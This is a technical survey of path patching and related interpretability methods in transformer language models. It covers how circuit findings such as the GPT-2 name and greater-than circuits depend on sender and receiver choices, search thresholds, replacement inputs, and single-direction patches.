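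Liu and colleagues' description of the Shapley value as the mean over all contexts is correct for this network but not in general. Suppose the output is 1 only if three paths are all clean. Each path then has an effect only when the other two are clean, which is one of its four contexts, so its plain mean is 1/4 and the three means add up to 3/4. The Shapley value gives that context a weight of 1/3, because each path comes last in a third of all orders, so each path gets 1/3 and the total is 1.

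Computing exact Shapley values is impossible for most networks. In a small digit classifier that Liu and colleagues studied, a single neuron has 16,384 paths to the output through the next two layers, so each path has 2^16,383 contexts. Their own measure, Complete Path Contribution, avoids this by moving the input gradually from the replacement to the clean value. At each step it multiplies the gradients along the path by the change in the input, and it adds up the results. For the path from a through c in the toy network, the gradient with respect to a is −tb when the input is a fraction t of the way, so the total is

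−∫₀¹ t·ab dt = −ab/2

which is the Shapley value. The contributions of all the paths always add up to the change in the output, but they are equal to the Shapley values only for certain networks, such as those that are linear in each path's input while the others stay fixed.

The gradual change also solves the problem that gradient searches have with an OR. In the toy OR receiver with two signals of 1, each signal has a gradient of 1 during the first half of the change and 0 during the second, so each gets a credit of 0.5. In an AND receiver, max(0, x − 1), the gradient is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so each signal again gets 0.5. As with the Shapley value, the credit is right but doesn't distinguish an OR from an AND.

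In the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues measured the patching effects of one neuron's 100 strongest paths in 3,001 contexts. In most contexts, they set a random selection of the other 127 neurons in its layer to their values on a black image. A path's contribution stayed close to its effect with no other neuron patched, and the difference was much smaller than many of the variations in its effect between contexts. A single patching score for a path in such a network can therefore depend heavily on what else the experimenter has patched.

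### How much redundancy do trained models have?

Makou and colleagues provide indirect evidence from the copying circuits in five Pythia models. They ran a greedy noising search on tokens from four frequency ranges and on a mixture of all four, and repeated each search three times with newly sampled text. If a model contains many ORs, the search should keep different edges each time, but the resulting circuits should work equally well.

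That is roughly what happened. In the smallest model, 68% to 73% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency range, compared with only 21% to 27% in the largest model. Yet when Makou and colleagues tested circuits on the text used for another repetition, the circuits' accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on the text from their own repetition.

Alone, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, where a low starting accuracy made the estimate unreliable.

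However, these models do not seem to contain two complete, separate circuits for copying like those in Wang and colleagues' example. When Makou and colleagues removed a whole circuit and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. A second, independent circuit would have kept the model working. The alternatives are more likely to be short detours around connections that all the circuits need. The comparisons do not show which edges can replace which. Some of the variation may also come from edges with effects so close to the threshold that the search keeps them in one run and drops them in the next.

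Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested combinations directly, but with neurons instead of paths. The models answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. The answer counted as changed if the intermediate answer got a higher logit than the right one.

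| Model | Questions | Changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that changes the answer | Questions with two such subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

For 17 of the 28 questions whose answer could be changed, either of two separate groups of neurons was enough to change it. Twelve random neurons from the same layers never changed the answer.

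Replacing either group's activations makes the model switch from "Scar" to "Simba". So "Scar" depends on both groups keeping their normal activations (an AND), unlike a case where two routes are each enough to produce the right answer. "Simba" requires a change in only one of the groups (an OR). Whether an experiment shows redundancy or joint dependence can therefore depend on which answer the experimenter is trying to explain.

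Much of the effect also comes from counting only whether the answer changes. Suppose the logit difference is 2 and each of six neurons lowers it by 1. Any three of them change the answer, so the six can be split into two separate groups that are each enough, even though the neurons do not interact. Yavuz found that the effects were mostly additive. Sums of single-neuron effects, scaled down somewhat, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variance between subsets in the typical question, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the chosen threshold. A subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, which suggests mild overlap.

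Separate groups were more common when the models were less confident, which fits this explanation. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a logit difference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one, though Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data. In another experiment, on capital cities, the effects of 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B were almost perfectly additive and no pair interacted noticeably. Even so, 8 of 10 questions had two separate subsets of neurons that each produced at least half of the full effect.

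The way Yavuz selected the neurons also makes hidden redundancy hard to find. Six of the 12 had the largest effects when changed alone, and the other six had the next largest effects according to a gradient estimate. Two neurons that could fully replace each other would score zero on both measures, so the selection would probably have left them out.

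## How does the choice of sender and receiver change the answer?

Yavuz's choice of 12 neurons limited which alternatives that experiment could find. In path patching, the experimenter makes similar choices about what counts as a component, which input of a receiver to change and which connections to test. A poor choice can lead the experimenter to miss a route, merge it with another or attribute it to the wrong sender.

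### Queries, keys and values

An attention head has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and the same signal can help the answer through one and hurt it through another. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate token heads help through the values of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that they hurt through the keys, where patching heads 0.1 and 3.0 raised the logit difference.

For example, suppose an S-inhibition head gives the second "John" an attention weight of 0.5 and the value there has a strength of 2, so the head writes a signal of 1. Suppose also that replacing the duplicate token signal would raise the weight to 0.7 through the keys and lower the value to 1.4. (These numbers are invented.)

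| Input patched | Attention weight | Value | Signal written | Score (drop from 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | – |
| Values | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Keys | 0.7 | 2 | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| Both | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The duplicate token head has two large effects that nearly cancel. A researcher who treated the whole receiving head as one receiver would therefore get a score of 0.02 and conclude that the duplicate token head hardly matters. The separate scores add up to −0.10 instead of 0.02 because the weight and the value interact.

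Testing only one of a receiver's inputs can also miss senders. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are in the published name circuit only because Wang and colleagues tested the keys of the S-inhibition heads as well as the values. They suspect these heads amplify the position signal by changing how much attention the second "John" gets.

For the name movers, however, they tested only the queries. They considered the values uninteresting because these heads copy the name they attend to, and expected the keys at "Mary" to contain little information about the task because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence. The later paper *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* casts doubt on the assumption about the keys. It finds heads in the first layers that write features at "Mary", which the name movers then use to attend to it.

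*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* gives an example in which the right name comes second: "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token. Name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions match. When the right name comes first, the match relies on more general cues about sentence structure. An automated procedure with a language model as judge produced these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. But if they are roughly right, half of this route runs through the name movers' keys, which the original search did not cover.

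An experimenter can use the model's weights to decide which inputs to test. The communication map by Wang gives every pair of heads a separate score for the query, key and value input of the later head:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, R is the matrix through which the chosen input reads, and ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the two matrices had random orientations, C² would average 1/768 in GPT-2 small. The whole map takes 15 seconds to compute for this model, but it is only limited help in narrowing the search, because 70% to 89% of head pairs in the models Wang studied score far above or below chance.

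### What counts as a direct connection

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, so a head's measured effect on the receiver also includes its effect through those layers.

The number of such paths depends heavily on the sender. Seven MLP layers lie between duplicate token head 0.1 and S-inhibition head 7.9, and the signal can go through or around each of them. The "direct" edge therefore contains 2⁷ = 128 paths, only one of which avoids every MLP layer. One MLP layer lies between induction head 6.9 and the same receiver, so that edge contains two paths. Comparing the two edge scores therefore partly means comparing what the MLP layers do with each signal.

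Knockout results show that the MLP layers can't be ignored. GPT-2 small still did the name task well when any single MLP layer after the first was knocked out, but it failed when all of them were knocked out.

The alternative is to treat MLP layers as components with their own edges. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) did this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 sensibly continues. They scored GPT-2 small by the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, which averaged 81.7%. Their replacement sentences changed the start year's last two digits to 01, which made almost any end year valid.

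"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" first patched each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers along its direct path to the logits. The largest effects came from MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP layer cannot read the start year from an earlier position, so some head must move it. The paper then made each MLP layer the receiver in turn, starting from the last. Layers 10 and 11 relied mostly on earlier MLP layers, layer 9 relied on both earlier MLP layers and head 9.1, and layer 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

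Because the MLP layers were components, Hanna and colleagues could also separate each one's direct effect from its effect through later MLP layers:

| MLP layer | Performance lost: direct path patched | Performance lost: paths through later MLP layers patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly. The model still scored 72.7% when only the circuit (these MLP layers, the seven heads and the connections between them) received the clean input. When the circuit received the replacement input and everything else received the clean one, the score fell to −36.6%.

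The heads and the MLP layers also write different content. Hanna and colleagues converted each component's output directly into logits and found that the heads mainly raised the logit of the start year itself, here 32, while MLP layers 9 and 10 raised the logits of the years above it. If the experimenter does not count MLP layers as components, the heads appear to produce the comparison, although they mostly supply one of the numbers being compared.

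Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, use an automated form of path patching that excludes MLP layers as components. On the same task in GPT-2 small, it found a circuit of eight attention heads that kept 80% of the original logit difference. This result is compatible with the MLP layers doing the comparison, but the circuit can't show that they do. They were still running during the test and could compare the years once they had the year from the heads.

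The method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it does not trace which earlier components caused the layer to write that signal. If a route runs from a head through an MLP layer to a receiver, Wang and colleagues would credit the head, this method would identify the MLP layer, and Hanna and colleagues would report both steps.

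### Groups, thresholds and search order

Patching into several receivers at once saves computation but hides differences between them. The four S-inhibition heads, for example, do not seem equally important. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, removed the small part of each head's output that best matches the query input of name mover 9.9. They then measured how much more attention 9.9 gave to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. This margin generally fell by 7% to 14% but hardly changed when they edited head 7.3. A signal that enters 7.3 may therefore matter much less than the same signal entering 8.6, and a joint patch into all four heads cannot show this.

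Hanna and colleagues similarly grouped paths on the output side. To test which components act through MLP layer 10, they patched its direct path to the logits together with its path through layer 11. This gives the right total for layer 10 but doesn't show which of the two paths a particular head depends on.

A backward search from the logits, like the one that found the name circuit, also selects which components to keep at each step. It never tests the routes into a component it discards. If that search had discarded the S-inhibition heads, it would not have reached the duplicate token or induction heads through them.

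Andersen and colleagues automated this search, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the cut-off. They keep a sender with score x if

|x| − |average score| > K × standard deviation

where the average and standard deviation cover all senders tested for that receiver. They also ignore a receiver's senders entirely unless at least one score exceeds a minimum ε. The table shows the number of heads their search kept for the name task in GPT-2 small, and how much of the model's logit difference remained with all other heads on the replacement input.

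| Minimum ε | K = 1 | K = 1.5 | K = 2 | K = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 115 heads, 114% | 112 heads, 112% | 46 heads, 111% | 27 heads, 106% |
| 0.01 | 34 heads, 113% | 31 heads, 110% | 25 heads, 105% | 21 heads, 97% |
| 0.02 | 23 heads, 94% | 19 heads, 53% | 18 heads, 41% | 13 heads, 27% |

The circuit can include anywhere from 13 to 115 of the model's 144 heads. Performance alone does not determine the right size, since 46 heads perform almost as well as 112. In the last row, a slightly stricter K removes only four heads but lowers performance from 94% to 53%. This could happen if the search dropped an important receiver and the routes into it, but the totals do not show which heads were removed.

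The rule can also miss one of two routes into the same receiver. Suppose a receiver has 72 possible senders, of which one scores 1, one scores 0.2 and the rest score 0. With K = 2, the cut-off is about 0.25, so the search discards the weaker sender. Without the stronger sender, the cut-off would be about 0.05 and the search would keep the weaker one, even though its effect is the same.

Andersen and colleagues make the cut-off stricter for senders in early layers, where they consider the scores noisier. They add 2/√(lH) to K, where l is the sender's layer, counted from one, and H is the number of heads per layer. With K = 1, duplicate token head 0.1 has to stand out by 1.58 standard deviations, while induction head 6.9 has to stand out by only 1.22. If both heads had the same score, the search could keep the induction route and drop the duplicate token route.

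The accelerated version of the search prunes the model first and searches only among the remaining heads. This reduces computation time by 60% to 93%, but the search cannot recover a head that pruning has removed. On the name task in GPT-2 large, the ordinary search kept 193 heads. Pruning removed about 90 of these before the accelerated search began, and that search kept 92 heads, all among the 193. Performance fell from 93% to 68%.

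People who search by hand also skip some receivers. In their main search, Hanna and colleagues did not trace the inputs to head 9.1, partly because they would have had to test its queries, keys and values separately. In a later analysis of the circuit's heads, patching the queries and keys lowered performance by 15%, while patching the values disrupted it completely. They traced the values back to MLP layers 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. They did not pursue the queries, although they found that different components influence them.

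### Signals smaller than a head

Even a well-chosen edge can carry two signals. For example, the edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers carries both position and name. To separate the two signals without designing a new replacement sentence, the experimenter has to split the sending head's output.

Merullo and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts. In GPT-2 small it turns the matrix W that a head applies to the residual stream, before weighting by attention, into a sum of 64 parts:

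W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each part of a head measures how far the residual stream points along a direction v and writes a proportional amount along a direction u. Computing the weight-based score C separately for each part showed that one part of head 8.6 matched the query input of name mover 9.9 far better than the other 63, with a score five standard deviations above the average. Two parts of duplicate token head 3.0 also matched the values of the S-inhibition heads unusually well.

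One experiment tested what one part of head 8.10 conveys by replacing the head's whole output with a vector along the direction that part writes. The vector's length and sign were varied on 200 sentences, half of them with the right name first. One sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name in every sentence, and the other made it avoid the second. The vector comes from the model's weights and contains no information about the sentence, so this part carries a name's position but not the name itself.

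The result also suggests that the position signal may encode the order of the names. Wang and colleagues thought it mainly encoded the distance between the two "Johns", because lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference. But a longer opening changes neither the distance nor the order, so their test fits both readings.

Merullo and colleagues did not find such a narrow channel between the previous token heads and the keys of the induction heads. When they scored whole heads instead of parts, the results were too noisy to pick out known connections, but Wang's map did recover the induction circuits from whole heads. Both findings could be right if the connection between the previous token heads and the induction heads is strong but spread over many directions. Patching only one or two directions would then underestimate the induction route relative to the duplicate token route.

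The same decomposition can split the input of an attention head. The score that decides how much position i attends to position j is a sum of products:

score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the stream vectors at the two positions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* reports that when a GPT-2 small head attends strongly to one token, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms usually account for the score, and often only two or three. Previous token head 4.11 mostly uses a single term. Duplicate token head 3.0 uses many, probably because it has to compare whole tokens to tell whether they are identical.

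In the same paper, Franco and Crovella use these terms to trace circuits from a single run, without a replacement input. Their later paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), identifies small signals with a provable causal effect on where a head attends. The 2026 version tests every pair of an earlier component and a direction, then removes the most influential pairs until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average circuit from 639 edges to 154. Most of the remaining signals use only one direction.

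A patch that changes attention may not change the answer, so the experimenter still has to check the logits. Specifying a direction also doesn't replace specifying a sender, because several heads can write the same feature. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four heads do this at "Kelly". A patch along that feature's direction in the residual stream would change all four contributions, and only a patch that also specifies the sender can separate them.

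The size of the sender also matters in MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path from each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 to the logits and found that most had almost no effect. None of the important neurons computed "greater than" alone. Each neuron always raises the logits for certain years and lowers them for others, and the input changes only how strongly. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the comparison, so in this case single neurons would be too small a unit for describing what the route does.

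### Routes that change where a head attends

Some methods hold attention weights fixed and study only the information the heads move. This simplifies the analysis, but any route through queries or keys then scores zero. In the name circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. If the name movers' attention were frozen, the duplicate token and induction routes would both seem to end at the S-inhibition heads.

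*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in attribution graphs, which Anthropic uses to trace a model's computation on one prompt. The nodes are features, patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts, and the edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. Earlier graphs froze the attention weights and summed the contributions of all heads.

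For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

A second example shows how adding up the heads can merge two routes. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graph traces both answers back to similar features at the word "banana", but different heads carry the signal. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. The colour determines which set is active by changing the queries, so a graph with frozen attention misses the influence of the one word that differs between the questions. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening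 a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one only in the queries of these heads, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

To include such routes, they write each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key, and record how much each head contributes to every edge. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they place features at every layer to keep any edge from passing through more than one head in a row.

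The query-key pairs revealed two routes inside the same heads. The model predicts "Sue" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". One pair matches "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key, which is ordinary induction. Another matches a feature for names of aunts and uncles in both the query and the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little, so the two matches work almost independently. Patching the whole query would remove both matches at once.

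The method explains the scores better than it explains the attention weights. A position's weight depends on how its score compares with the scores of all other positions, so a head may attend to "Sue" partly because something lowers the scores elsewhere. The method calculates these negative contributions, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand.

Freezing attention patterns is still reasonable when the question is only what information the heads move. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) applies path patching to the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, deliberately ignoring changes in attention patterns, and finds that the middle layers matter most. Because the method ignores those changes, a layer that mainly redirects the attention of later heads could be important for negation and still score close to zero.

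## How much depends on the replacement input?

Even with the sender and receiver fixed, an edge's score depends on which replacement input the experimenter chooses, because path patching measures only the part of the sender's signal that differs between the original and replacement inputs.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small's name circuit, where they patched whole heads. When the replacement sentence had three unrelated names, induction head 5.5 had the second largest effect of all 144 heads. When the replacement swapped the names in the original sentence, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. This is probably because swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout leaves the repeated name in the same place, so the induction heads send the same position signal on both inputs.

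### Zero, mean, noise or another prompt

An experimenter can replace a signal with zeros, with its average over many inputs, with its value on a noisy version of the clean input, or with its value on another prompt. Suppose a head writes a signal of strength 5 on every sentence and adds 1 if a name repeats. On the clean sentence it writes 6. (These numbers are invented.)

| Replacement | New signal | Change |
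|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean over sentences, half with a repeated name | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Matched sentence without a repeated name | 5 | 1 |
| Matched sentence with a different repeated name | 6 | 0 |
| Clean sentence with noise added | depends on the noise | – |

Replacing the signal with zero mostly measures the effect of removing its constant part, which is unrelated to repeated names but which later components may need to work normally. Replacing it with the mean keeps the constant part, but the mean combines sentences with and without a repeated name, and it may be a vector that no sentence produces. Replacing it with the signal from a matched sentence isolates the effect of the repeated name, provided that the matched sentence differs from the clean one in little else.

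The choice of replacement input does not always matter. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how six pairs of early MLP layers in GPT-2 small interact on the task of continuing a span of years, using two replacements: the mean over sentences with the start year 01 and the value from one matched sentence. The interactions had the same sign under both replacements and differed by less than 0.05. One would expect this agreement, though, because both replacements remove the same fact. By contrast, removing a path gave very different scores from giving it a replacement input in the benchmark results for Isolating Path Effects.

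### Noise and another number in GPT-2

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two replacement inputs, noise and a matched prompt, on the text "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 usually continues with another number, often a round one or one somewhat larger than N. They wanted to know which heads use N to shape this prediction.

The experiment tested one head at a time, with the replacement input on all paths through that head and the clean input everywhere else. The replacement was either the same text with a different number or the clean input with random noise added. The effect was measured as the KL divergence between the original and patched predictions, which is 0 when the two are identical. More heads looked important with the noise than with the different number.

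Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small show why. Without any patching, the model gives an 88.1% probability to a number coming next.

| Heads patched | Replacement | Probability of a number | KL divergence | KL divergence among numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Noise | 82.5% | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| 5.6 | Another number | 88.0% | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 6.1 | Noise | 83.9% | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| 6.1 | Another number | 88.3% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
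| All | Noise | 26.9% | 2.328 | 0.883 |
| All | Another number | 88.1% | 3.108 | 3.393 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the two heads help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can destroy that information, but another number preserves it. The last two rows fit this explanation. When every head gets another number, the model is just as likely as before to predict a number, but the numbers it predicts are quite different.

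The noise therefore tests whether the model needs the head to receive an intelligible token there, while the matched prompt tests whether the output depends on which number the head receives. A head that only recognises that the token is a number matters in the first test but not in the second. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the matched prompt partly because it keeps activations closer to their normal range, but they concede that nobody can tell which result represents the model better without knowing the mechanism.

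Few heads seem to matter for the question they asked. Keeping the clean input only for heads 9.1 and 8.8 recovered 72.8% on their measure, and keeping it for eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0%. Head 9.1 is also the one that stood out when Hanna and colleagues studied the comparison of years.

### Why noising and denoising can disagree

The replacement input also affects how far noising and denoising agree. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this with four runs. Let h be a component's clean output, and let r be everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes. Let h′ and r′ be the same quantities on the replacement input, and let Y be the score as a function of the stream. Then

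denoising effect = Y(r′ + h) − Y(r′ + h′)

noising effect = Y(r + h) − Y(r + h′)

Their difference is the interaction term. If Y is smooth,

|interaction| ≤ ‖h − h′‖ × ‖r − r′‖ × C

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and C is the largest curvature of Y in the region between the four runs, meaning how quickly its slope changes there. For instance, let Y(z) = z², with h = 1, r = 2 and both replacement values 0. Noising gives 9 − 4 = 5 and denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the interaction is 4. The curvature of z² is 2 everywhere, so the bound is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 as well. If Y were a straight line, the interaction would be 0 at any distance.

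An experimenter can't change the model's curvature but can choose a replacement that changes the activations less. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the effect of distance by gradually moving the patched output of six heads from its clean value to its replacement value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

They then ranked all attention heads by noising and by denoising and computed the correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 small it was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where a single word changes between singular and plural, and 0.919 for the name task with the names swapped. It was 0.603 for gender bias, 0.513 for the comparison of years and 0.509 for the name task with three unrelated names. In some larger models the correlation was even lower, at 0.10 for years in GPT-2 XL and, as mentioned earlier, 0.15 for names in GPT-2 medium.

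High agreement is not enough reason to prefer a replacement. Swapping the names makes the two rankings agree much better than using three unrelated names does, but it is also the replacement that hides the induction heads. With unrelated names, those heads are visible only in one direction, as the averages over 1,000 pairs of sentences show:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
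| 0.1 | Duplicate token | −0.14 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |

Someone who relied on denoising would conclude that neither the duplicate token route nor the induction route helps the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that these heads contribute only when the right downstream components are active. A more specific reason may be that the replacement sentence mentions Alice, Bob and Charlie, so the name movers have no "Mary" or "John" to copy, and a restored position signal can only direct them to one of the wrong names. Restoring the output of 9.9 works because that output already contains "Mary". A replacement sentence with the same two names, but with the repeated one in the other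 position, would avoid this problem.

Head 9.9 has the opposite pattern. Its output is very effective by itself but adds little when the rest of the model has the clean input. Vaidvanathan and colleagues associate negative interactions with heads that can back each other up, but their follow-up shows that the sign of the interaction doesn't identify the backups. Three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact. The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction was close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were knocked out.

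Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced.

Benchmarks may hide this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into model weights, and a method can do well on these models without handling interactions. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects are usually additive.

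### From heads to edges

The subtraction that Vaidvanathan and colleagues use for whole components also works for an edge, with the edge's signal e in place of h and everything else that affects the score, b, in place of r. To denoise an edge, the experimenter runs the model on the replacement input and gives the receiver the input it would have if only the sender's signal were clean. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' formula for several components, which adds an interaction for every group of two or more, also works for sets of edges.

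The bound needs more care for a patched edge. A head's output joins a stream that all later components read, so the score is a function of one vector. Patching an edge changes what the receiver reads while other components still read the unpatched stream, so the score depends on both the receiver's input and the unpatched stream. A similar bound holds if the score is smooth, but C then has to measure how much the effect of e changes with b. For an edge straight to the logits, with all other components frozen, the logit difference is a weighted sum of the stream's entries apart from the final rescaling, so that rescaling is the only source of interaction. An edge into a name mover's query can have a much larger interaction because attention weights depend nonlinearly on the query.

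The values measured for heads do not transfer to edges. The figures for head 3.0, for example, include its influence on every later component, whereas an edge score covers only one connection and its downstream effects. The noising and denoising rankings could agree more or less closely for edges than for heads.

### Can a patch open a route the model does not normally use?

Patching an edge combines one signal from the replacement input with all the others from the clean input, and it may be that no real sentence produces this combination. The risk is especially clear when two routes carry the same content, because their signals agree on every real sentence. Suppose the signals a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the replacement input, and the receiver computes

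b − 3 × max(0, b − a)

When a = b, the second term is 0 and the output is b. Patching a alone makes the signals differ, and the output falls from 1 to −2. The edge scores 3, although replacing the whole input lowers the output by only 1. If the factor were 0.5 instead of 3, the edge would score 0.5, and the score would not look wrong.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use the term "hidden pathway" for a part of a network that is inactive on natural activations and becomes active under an intervention. In one of their examples, a unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for every natural activation vector of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). On this vector the unit outputs 0.5, which by itself makes the network answer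 "A". The intervention has the predicted effect, but through a unit that is inactive on natural class A inputs.

Interventions commonly produce unnatural activations, but these are not always a problem. Grant and colleagues tested three popular intervention methods, and all of them moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples differ from one another. For many purposes, this shift is harmless if the next component's weights map it to zero. But an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the intervention moves the activations and repeating it in different contexts.

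### The dispute over patching a single direction

The best-known case concerns patches of one direction within a component's activation, which researchers use to separate signals that share an edge. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

clean + ((replacement − clean) · v) v

so everything perpendicular to v keeps its clean value. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can appear to find a signal where the model has none.

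A toy network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₃ seems to carry the signal, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is 0 for every input. With a clean input of 1 and a replacement input of 5, patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, the same result as patching h₃. This happens because the diagonal combines h₁, which varies with the input, with h₂, which can affect the output.

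They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The clean and replacement sentences used the same names in a different order, so the repeated name changed position. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the intended effect on the output, to look for the position signal at the last token, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They searched the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found important, and separately searched the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in logit difference as a share of its original value. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

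| Patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden values but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions cannot affect the layer's output. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted a component as disconnected if it could not affect the name movers' queries, and removing that component made little difference.

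They think it possible but less likely that the MLP layer really carries two position signals that normally cancel, partly because they could still find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They expect to find such directions in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, whether or not the layer contributes to the task.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information, and they argue that the test would also reject good explanations. In the toy network, even h₃ has a part that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that everyone accepts keeps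 only 20% of its effect.

That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to length 1. With rescaling, which matches how Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction, h₃ and the diagonal both keep their full effect, because both reduce to the single direction that the output depends on. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40%, twice as much as h₃. The test doesn't single out h₃ in the toy network either way, which supports the reply's broader point. The MLP layer is different because its output has 768 dimensions, so two directions can still differ after their disconnected parts are removed.

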